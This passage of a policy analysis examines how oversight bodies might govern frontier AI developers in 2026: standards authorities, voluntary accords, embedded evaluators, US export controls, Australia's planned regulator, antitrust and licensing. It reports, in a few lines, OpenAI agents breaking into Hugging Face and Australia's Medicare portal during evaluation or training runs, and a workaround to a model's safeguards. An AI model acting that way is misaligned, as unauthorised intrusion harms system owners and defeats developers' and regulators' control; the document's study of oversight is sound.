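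Amodei's agency would have legal power from the start, but Congress would have to create it. Hassabis's body could start within months, and Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026) reports that he hoped to see it working before the end of 2026. Its power would depend on a later decision to make the tests compulsory. Yoshua Bengio, who leads the International AI Safety Report, understood the practical case for starting voluntarily but wanted a precise plan for moving to mandatory rules, according to Kahn. He also asked for independent audits of whether companies met the standards. Both requests seem right, because developers used to voluntary tests would have reason to say that the tests were not ready to become compulsory.

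A Council on Foreign Relations paper raises the risk that industry funding could weaken safety standards. Before the 2008 financial crisis, companies that issued bonds paid the agencies that rated them, and too many risky bonds received good ratings. The paper, written by a group that includes former AI officials from the National Security Agency and the US standards agency, would fund the definition of "safe" entirely from outside the industry, while AI companies could pay for shared testing equipment. It also warns that the body would be a prime target for spies because it would hold unreleased models from every leading developer, a problem FINRA never had.

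Foreign developers are harder to bring in. Once the tests became compulsory, a Chinese company would have to submit its models only if it wanted American customers. Kahn adds that access to the American market would give the body no leverage over a model that a government had built for its own military.

### The Standards Authority for Frontier AI

For a while, the US government seemed likely to create the body that Hassabis wanted. In July the White House was considering an AI standards body under the SEC, according to a Bloomberg report that Kahn cites. *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) describes how a draft executive order then failed to win enough support within the administration.

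On 15 September OpenAI said it was working with Anthropic and Google on a standards body based on Hassabis's idea, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). Nine days later The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported, citing unnamed people familiar with the matter, that the companies planned to proceed without government oversight. They hoped to launch the body at the end of 2026 or early in 2027, under the tentative name Standards Authority for Frontier AI.

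There was no public sign of a launch by early December 2026. OpenAI has confirmed that the three companies are working on a body, but what is known of its functions comes from The Information's unnamed sources. 李, in *谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, lists four planned functions:

- supporting outside tests of models before release
- setting rules for how developers report safety and security incidents
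- defining how companies should carry out the voluntary promises they have already made
- certifying independent auditors

None of these is a power to fine a company or delay a model. Stan notes that nobody has explained how the authority would enforce its standards, and the working group had not decided whether the authority would test models itself. The US government's AI institute already does some of this work, but some members of the group thought it had too few resources.

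Membership was also undecided. Meta and many developers of open models were not expected to be in the first round of assessments, although the standards could apply to them later if their models became capable enough. Their absence would leave a large gap in coverage, while INPO covers every American nuclear plant and FINRA covers nearly every broker that deals with the public, so no competitor gains by staying out.

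Smaller companies worry instead that larger ones will use safety rules to shut them out. Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian developer Cohere, accused the leading American companies of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety. If three rivals write the safety test, they can write one that their own models pass easily and that a newcomer can't afford to take. A government supervisor could reject such a test, as the SEC can reject a rule proposed by FINRA.

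The lack of a supervisor could also create problems under competition law. American courts have shielded securities self-regulators from some antitrust claims because the SEC oversees them. Rivals that agreed to delay their products without such oversight could not count on the same protection, even if their reasons were good. The authority would probably face less legal risk from setting common tests and incident forms than from the coordinated slowdown in Hassabis's plan.

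### Promises at the White House

In late September 2026, President Trump and representatives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceXAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary 308-word agreement. It calls for leading developers to follow safety protocols and set up internal teams to monitor their own progress, according to an Associated Press report in the Los Angeles Times, *In Silicon Valley, AI founders cheer Trump's calls* (2026).

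The companies added deadlines at a meeting with officials on 3 December. They promised that by the end of the month they would hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls meant to keep models from getting into computer systems in unexpected ways. They also promised to have minimum standards for internal controls in place by 31 January 2027. *US Tech Companies to Introduce AI Oversight Standards by 2027* (2026), from the Russian state news agency Sputnik, quotes these commitments from a White House statement.

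An outside auditor is better than internal teams, but the companies choose and pay the auditor, much as shipowners choose a classification society. Shipping also has port officials who can detain a vessel, while the accord has no equivalent. The White House did not directly answer when the Associated Press asked how it would monitor the companies.

Sarah Myers West, a former adviser to the Federal Trade Commission who now helps to run the research group AI Now, says the accord is also vaguer than the voluntary commitments that companies made under President Biden, which included specific guidelines for tests and transparency reports. She argues that self-regulation has consistently failed. David Robinson, who had recently left OpenAI's safety team, called the accord "no substitute for hard law". In October 2026, scientists called voluntary commitments insufficient in a letter.

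A voluntary promise can still have legal consequences, because the FTC may treat breaking a public promise as a deceptive practice. The FTC has opened an investigation into OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies. An auditor's report could be useful evidence in such a case if the FTC saw it. But the FTC's chairman also sits on the president's new Super Intelligence Force, which aims to keep the United States dominant in AI, so companies may doubt that he would act harshly.

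Other governments have mostly asked for voluntary cooperation as well. Ten AI companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and France's Mistral, signed the Paris Call that President Macron promoted at Bridgetown. They agreed to allow some independent tests, give early warnings and shut systems down when something goes wrong, according to BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security*. Google and Meta had not signed when Canada joined, and it was unclear how anyone would enforce the promises. In *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026), Britain's AI Security Institute likewise offers to develop good practice with companies and says it is not seeking to impose requirements.

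### Evaluators inside the company

Testing a model just before release is too late to prevent some dangers. OpenAI's agents reached Hugging Face and the Australian Medicare portal during evaluation or training runs. The AI Security Institute also finds that risks now emerge earlier, during development.

An embedded evaluator is an outside assessor with continuing, staff-level access inside a developer. The evaluator could follow a training run from the start, read internal test records and ask engineers about anything odd, instead of just getting a finished model for a few weeks. This would also remedy a weakness that the Council on Foreign Relations describes: companies now grant access at their own discretion, one release at a time and under confidentiality agreements.

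In September 2026 Amodei committed Anthropic to embedded evaluators and Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same, as ANI reported in *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development...* (2026). The Los Angeles Times reported that by mid-October OpenAI was still completing contracts with outside assessors, and that Anthropic said it was bringing in independent evaluators.

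The nuclear industry has had a similar arrangement since the late 1970s. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission normally stations at least two resident inspectors at each American plant. They can go almost anywhere on the site without notice, and they report to the regulator, which pays them and moves them to another plant after some years so that they do not become too close to the staff. An embedded evaluator might see the work equally well but be on a contract that the developer can decline to renew. Graham Steele, a former US Treasury official, warns that evaluators whom a company hires are open to undue pressure.

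The Medicare breach shows why an evaluator would need a contractual right to warn an affected government without the company's permission. OpenAI's own staff took weeks to notice the breach, and one or two outside evaluators might have done no better. But an evaluator with that right might have avoided most of the delay between the discovery and OpenAI's email to Australia.

Employees already face this difficulty. In October three researchers said that OpenAI had fired them and wrote that "fear and unclear rules" were holding back safety work. OpenAI replied that they had broken clear policies on handling sensitive information. Whoever is right, an evaluator needs to know before starting which facts it may share with a regulator, and needs a contract that the company can't end over a finding it dislikes.

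A law could settle both points. Several bipartisan bills in Congress would require independent audits, incident reports or evaluations before release, but none had passed by late November 2026, according to Tam's *United States*. The states have moved faster. California has required large developers to publish their safety plans and report critical incidents since January 2026, and New York's law takes effect in January 2027. Illinois will require annual independent audits from 2028, so developers there will no longer choose whether an outsider checks their compliance.

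## Which features do not carry over to private AI developers?

Illinois can order developers to hire auditors because its laws bind companies that do business there. An international organisation cannot pass such laws, and governments designed most features of existing organisations for member states. Only some of these features can be adapted to work on companies.

### Treaty obligation

Companies are not parties to treaties, so a government normally accepts treaty duties and then passes a law that makes companies carry them out. The Chemical Weapons Convention requires each member to ban everyone on its territory, including companies, from doing what the convention forbids states to do. Each member must also apply its criminal law to its own citizens abroad.

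Deep-sea mining is a partial exception. The International Seabed Authority, which manages the ocean floor beyond national waters, signs contracts directly with mining companies, although a member state has to sponsor each company and make sure it follows the rules. In 2025 The Metals Company, a Canadian firm whose subsidiaries hold two of these contracts, instead asked the United States, which has never joined the authority, for permission to mine the international seabed. Contracts with AI developers would have the same weakness if a developer could get a licence from a government outside the system.

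Frontier developers have fewer countries they could move to, because they need huge numbers of chips and a great deal of electricity. Belfield, in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, expects international governance to focus on five to ten of the world's biggest companies. Most frontier developers are American or Chinese, so laws in those two countries could cover nearly all the training that matters, while a treaty that every other country ratified would miss most of it. Belfield proposes that home governments bar companies that refuse oversight from accumulating the chips they need for a frontier training run. Unlike a fine, this would stop a company before it built a dangerous model.

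### Washington's control over access

At 5.21 pm on 12 June 2026, Anthropic received a letter from the US Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, restricting two of its models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The company would need a licence before it gave either model to any "foreign person" anywhere, and faced criminal and civil penalties if it disobeyed, according to Business Standard's *Howard Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models*. The letter did not explain why. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) adds that the order covered the company's own foreign employees. Anthropic complied that evening by switching off both models.

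Under American export rules, letting a foreigner use controlled technology can count as an export even inside the United States. National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* describes the order as the first known use of these rules on a particular frontier model. It notes that the rules can also cover indirect use, such as when a customer's software automatically sends requests to the model.

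Anthropic believed that the government had learned of a way around Fable 5's safeguards, and argued that other companies' models could find the same software flaws without such a workaround. On 26 June the government allowed Anthropic to release Mythos 5, but not Fable 5, to selected American institutions, as Reuters' *US allows Anthropic to release Mythos AI to 'trusted' US organizations* (2026) reports. Foreign employees of those institutions and of Anthropic no longer needed a licence. A lawyer at a free speech group complained that nobody knew how officials had picked the institutions. The administration lifted the restrictions on both models on 30 June, according to Miller's *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* (2026).

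A government request can be enough to make a private developer delay a release. In June, OpenAI delayed the full launch of its GPT-5.6 model because the government asked it to, and limited access to a small group of partners whose details it had shared with officials.

Britain then lost its early access to new American models. Its AI Security Institute had helped test Fable 5's safeguards before launch. In September Bloomberg reported that the Trump administration had told OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models until US authorities considered them secure. LBC's *White House reinstates UK access to new AI models for safety tests* reported that Anthropic stopped British officials from reviewing Mythos 5.1. On 11 October Reuters' *US reverses course on request that AI developers not share models* reported that the administration had reversed its decision after British lobbying. The British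 AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, was confident that the institute could test the latest models. But when he was asked how long the arrangement would last, he said that a country relying on someone else's technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome", according to NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy*.

A contract between Anthropic and the British institute would probably not have prevented the interruption. Courts rarely make a company do what its own government forbids, and a company that needs its government's goodwill has good reason to comply even with a non-binding request. Testers therefore need a promise from the developer's home government as well as from the developer. The United States could, for example, grant named foreign institutes a standing export licence and agree to give notice and reasons before suspending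 it.

Home-state control is also useful in an emergency, because an international incident team could ask the home state to switch a model off. Anthropic accepts that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but wants a process set by law that is transparent, fair and based on technical facts. Such a process would make the use of this power more predictable for foreign governments too.

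### Australia's conditions for doing business

A country without frontier developers can still set conditions for selling to its people. Australia's plan of 10 November 2026, which followed the breach of its Medicare portal, would apply to "all frontier AI companies that wish to operate in Australia", in the words of a ministers' statement that iTnews' *Gov proposes AI safety regulator* quotes. Piper Alderman lists six duties. Companies would have to:

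- maintain security controls at every stage of development and deployment
- identify and manage serious risks from their models
- allow independent evaluation
- notify the government of incidents rapidly
- publish their safety and security frameworks
- respond to new standards as the technology changes

A new regulator would impose penalties, and the Australian AI Safety Institute would assess the models. According to Boston 25 News' *Australia to launch AI safety regulator after OpenAI's breach*, incidents would include "misaligned behavior", defined as conduct that conflicts with the developer's intentions. The rule would therefore cover an agent that broke into a system without being told to.

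Australia can do this without American consent because the leading developers have Australian customers. The regulator could fine them for breaking Australian rules even if they trained their models in California. The EU's AI Act has the same reach and allows fines of up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, for developers of general-purpose models.

The government also accepted a review's recommendation to consider a new "failure to prevent" offence. According to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach*, a company would commit the offence if its model caused harm that the company had not taken reasonable steps to prevent. This might fill a legal gap, since it is unclear whether the portal breach broke any Australian law, and the police have not opened a criminal investigation of OpenAI.

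The plan is weaker against a company that can do without Australian customers. Meta said in 2024 that it would withhold a new model from the much larger EU market because the rules there were unpredictable. A fine would also do little to a foreign developer that gives its model away and has no Australian business. If the US government again told developers to withhold models from foreign testers, a company might have to disobey one of the two governments or leave the Australian market.

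Australia's parliamentary committee on AI also wants embedded evaluators. According to Piper Alderman, it suggests that companies that train their models abroad could meet the requirements through the international network of AI institutes. Australia might then accept a British evaluation instead of sending its own staff to California. This would help a country with few evaluators, provided the British had access to the model.

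The committee recommends early access for Australian agencies only where companies train frontier models in Australia. The government is trying to attract such training because it expects to gain "access and influence". If it succeeds, Australia would have the chips and the model on its territory, which would give it some of the powers of a home state. The government plans to put its standards to parliament in 2027 but has not yet decided which companies they will cover or how they will protect confidential information.

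### Reciprocity between rivals

States keep many promises because other states keep theirs. If one party to a treaty seriously breaches it, the others may suspend their duties towards that party. Developers also find it easier to be careful when their competitors are. But if competing developers agree to hold back their products only if the others do too, they may be forming an illegal cartel.

The Sherman Act, the main American competition law, forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts usually condemn agreements between rivals to fix prices or limit output, whatever the reasons for them. They judge most other agreements by weighing the harm to competition against the benefits to it. A society of engineers banned competitive bidding, saying that such bidding would lead to dangerous buildings, but the Supreme Court rejected that defence in 1978. Under that ruling, companies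 cannot defend an agreement by arguing that competition itself is unsafe, and the case for AI developers agreeing to slow down together rests on roughly that argument.

The antitrust risk depends on what the companies agree to do. Three developers might, for example, share technical details of a new attack on their safeguards. According to Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust*, US authorities said in 2014 that sharing this kind of cybersecurity information was unlikely to cause problems, provided the companies left out prices, output and business plans. A joint decision to delay their next models by six months would be much riskier because, as Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* warns, it could count as an agreement to restrict output or slow innovation. If each company decided to wait without consulting the others, or a law made them all wait, there would be no agreement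 between rivals to challenge.

The National Cooperative Research and Production Act already gives companies some protection from antitrust suits. It makes courts weigh the benefits of joint research and, if the partners notify the authorities, limits damages to the actual loss instead of triple that amount. Holland & Knight calls this protection partial. The Act would cover joint work on a safety test far better than a promise to hold back products that each company had developed alone. Companies can also describe a plan to the Justice Department and ask whether it intends to sue, but a favourable answer would not stop a private competitor from suing.

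American officials and companies disagree about whether AI developers need an antitrust exemption to cooperate on safety. Amodei asked for a "narrow waiver" for some safety conversations, while OpenAI's chief lobbyist saw no need for a waiver to discuss safety, according to The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*. Federal Trade Commission chair Andrew Ferguson said everyone should be "deeply suspicious" of companies that ask for both regulation and an exemption. David Lawrence, a former policy director in the Justice Department's competition division, argues that agreements to prevent a catastrophe promote competition and are already lawful. No court has ruled on an agreement to slow AI development, so a company that relied on Lawrence's view would take a considerable risk.

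Clubic's *Les géants de l'IA veulent ralentir* recounts that the European Commission fined carmakers about $1 billion because, after working together on cleaner exhausts, they agreed not to do better than the law required. A joint AI safety standard should therefore set a minimum and leave every developer free to exceed it.

A slowdown would require promises between governments rather than between companies. The United States and China could agree on a limit, and each could then impose it on its own companies by law or as a condition of a licence. If China broke the agreement, the United States could lift its limit. An American company that suspected a rival of cheating would report it to the regulator but would still have to obey the limit.

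### Contribution of units

Companies can lend staff and computers much as states do, and nuclear operators already lend reviewers to inspect each other's plants. A developer can also provide its model directly. In Project Glasswing, Anthropic gives about 100 technology companies and other institutions access to its model Mythos so that they can look for weaknesses in critical software. Anthropic did not need a treaty to do this. However, *The "Safety" Cartel*, published by aicentral, cites an analysis arguing that the arrangement might breach the Sherman Act because members get a powerful tool that outsiders cannot use.

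Unlike a state that lends a battalion, a developer that lends a model keeps its own copies and can change them during the test, so the testers may approve a version that the public never uses. The contract should specify the exact version, the depth of access and the closing date, and require the developer to report later changes.

### Operational control and shareholders

A contract can give an outside director operational control of a test, including the right to stop it. But developers are unlikely to hand over control of their training runs or commercial services, because their own directors remain responsible for the consequences.

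Directors' duty to shareholders is a smaller obstacle than it may seem. Most large American companies are incorporated in Delaware, where courts generally do not overrule a business decision that directors made in good faith, on proper information and without a personal interest. A board that delayed a model to avoid a disaster would normally have this protection, even if the delay cost money. Anthropic and the company that runs OpenAI's business are public benefit corporations, whose directors must balance shareholders' financial interests against a stated public purpose and the interests of people the company affects. Only shareholders who hold a minimum stake, generally set at 2 per cent or less, can sue over that balance.

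Shareholders can also sue when directors neglect safety. In 2021 a Delaware court let Boeing's shareholders proceed with a suit against its directors for failing to monitor aircraft safety before the 737 MAX crashes. The directors settled for $237.5 million, which their insurers paid. Evaluators' reports could help an AI company's board avoid a similar suit if the board acted on them.

The stock market may influence private AI developers more than the courts do. Anthropic and OpenAI both filed confidentially for stock-market listings in 2026, and investors who dislike a slowdown can sell their shares or try to replace the directors. A legal requirement would help directors resist this pressure, because they are not allowed to break the law even when it would be profitable.

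A contract might still let an embedded evaluator halt a training run for up to three days while the national regulator decided whether to extend the halt. At $2 an hour for each chip, a run on 100,000 chips costs $4.8 million a day, so a mistaken three-day halt would waste about $14 million. A developer could afford that occasionally, and the organisation could agree to pay for clear mistakes. Only a national authority could make the developer stop for longer or switch off a model that customers were already using.

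### Legal immunity

A country's courts generally cannot try another state, or an international organisation's staff for their official work. This immunity stops a host government from using its courts to intimidate inspectors. A developer has no such immunity, so honestly reporting its own failures could lead to fines or lawsuits. Australia's committee recommends limited protection for reported information, which would help developers with regulators there but not necessarily with foreign courts or injured customers.

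Because inspectors have immunity, a company may be unable to sue either the inspector or the organisation if an inspector leaks a valuable method. The American law that put the Chemical Weapons Convention into effect addresses this well by letting companies sue the US government for harm that international inspectors do. A law on AI inspections could do the same, which would also give the home government a strong reason to insist on careful inspectors.

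Private evaluators have no immunity unless a law grants it. Their work includes breaking through safeguards, so their contracts need to authorise this explicitly and specify who pays if a test damages someone else's computers. Insurance could cover part of the cost, but in 2025 several American insurers asked regulators to let them exclude AI-related claims from ordinary business policies. A government might have to cover the largest losses, at least until insurers have enough data to price them.

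### Sharing of secrets

Allied governments share secrets under agreements that require each to protect what it receives and to ask before passing it on. Each can prosecute its own officials for leaks. Companies rely mainly on trade secret law. In the United States, information qualifies as a trade secret if it is valuable because others do not know it and its owner takes reasonable steps to keep it secret. The weights of an unreleased model and its training methods could both qualify.

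A developer does not lose trade secret protection by showing a secret to an evaluator who has promised confidentiality, although it may lose the secret if the evaluator leaks it. Trade secret law also does not stop a government from demanding safety information. In 1984 the US Supreme Court ruled that Monsanto, a pesticide company, could claim compensation if the government disclosed test data the company had submitted under a legal promise of confidentiality, but not for data submitted without that promise. An AI law should therefore specify, before developers submit anything, what testers may see and which findings the regulator may publish or send abroad.

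American law protects people who disclose a trade secret in confidence to a US official or a lawyer to report a suspected violation of the law, but it does not mention disclosures to foreign governments or international organisations. An evaluator who sent Australia confidential details of a breach could not count on this protection, which is another reason to write the right to warn into a contract or a law.

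The organisation can often avoid handling a developer's secrets. Its staff could work on the developer's computers, keep their notes there, and take away only the result and a description of the method. An incident notice can describe how an agent got into a computer system without revealing how the company trained the agent. This information would be enough for most warnings, but another laboratory could not repeat the test without its own access to the developer's computers.

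### Withdrawal

A state that leaves a treaty usually has to give notice. The Non-Proliferation Treaty requires three months' notice, which gives other governments some time to respond. A company can end a voluntary arrangement as soon as its contract allows, sell its business to another owner, or stop serving a country whose rules it dislikes. It can also publish its model's weights, after which no authority can recall the model, as TechCentral points out.

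Nuclear licensing is a better template than a treaty's withdrawal clause. An American reactor's licence stays in force after the plant shuts down until the owner has cleaned up the site, and the owner must set money aside for this while the plant is still running. An AI licence could similarly require a company that stopped frontier work to keep its models secure, preserve its records for ten years and answer questions about past incidents. A buyer would take on the same duties. The licence would have to require an evaluation before a company published model weights, since no later duty could undo publication.

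### The case for dealing with companies directly

Dealing with developers directly has advantages. There are few of them and they hold most of the expertise, while a treaty may need the consent of nearly 200 governments. Developers can also change a safeguard in every country at once, whereas governments would have to pass separate laws. Anthropic and OpenAI both promised embedded evaluators, and made their promises on the same day, without waiting for legislation.

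Developers could also benefit from international testing. Accascina argues that they submit to voluntary tests in Britain and the United States because they can show the results to customers as a credential. International testing would give them a credential for other markets and might spare them a different set of tests in every country. He proposes that the UN start with a small evaluation unit, built from existing assets such as its International Computing Centre. The unit would invite developers to extend their current British and American agreements to it.

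The unit would be cheap and quick to set up and would give countries without testers some independent information. But it would depend on Washington's tolerance, as the British institute discovered within months of Accascina's proposal. TechCentral quotes a more general objection from Tom Wheeler, a former chair of the US communications regulator. He says that bodies like FATF worked because breaking their rules carried real penalties, and that with voluntary compliance "the outcome is only a suggestion, not a standard".

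Governments can benefit from the companies' speed without relying on their goodwill if they start with voluntary tests and introduce compulsory ones later, as Hassabis proposed. Companies have less reason to obstruct rules that they already follow and that would also bind less careful competitors.

| Feature | Result | What it would take |
|---|---|---|
| Treaty obligation | Transfers with a substitute | A law in the developer's home state, or a condition for entering a market |
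| Reciprocity between rivals on slowing down | Fails | Governments exchange the promises and impose them on their own companies |
| Lending staff and computing power | Transfers | The usual rules on conflicts of interest |
| Lending an unreleased model | Transfers with a substitute | A detailed contract and a standing export licence for foreign testers |
| Operational control of a test | Transfers with a substitute | A contract that gives the director the right to stop the test |
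| Operational control of training runs and commercial services | Fails | Orders from a national regulator, after a short halt under contract at most |
| Legal immunity | Transfers with a substitute | Limits on the use of reported information, compensation from the home state, and insurance |
| Sharing technical warnings about attacks | Transfers | A common format that leaves out business plans |
| Sharing models and training methods | Transfers with a substitute | Confidentiality rules set by law in advance, and testing on the developer's computers |
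| Withdrawal after notice | Transfers with a substitute | Licence duties that continue after the company stops work or changes owner |
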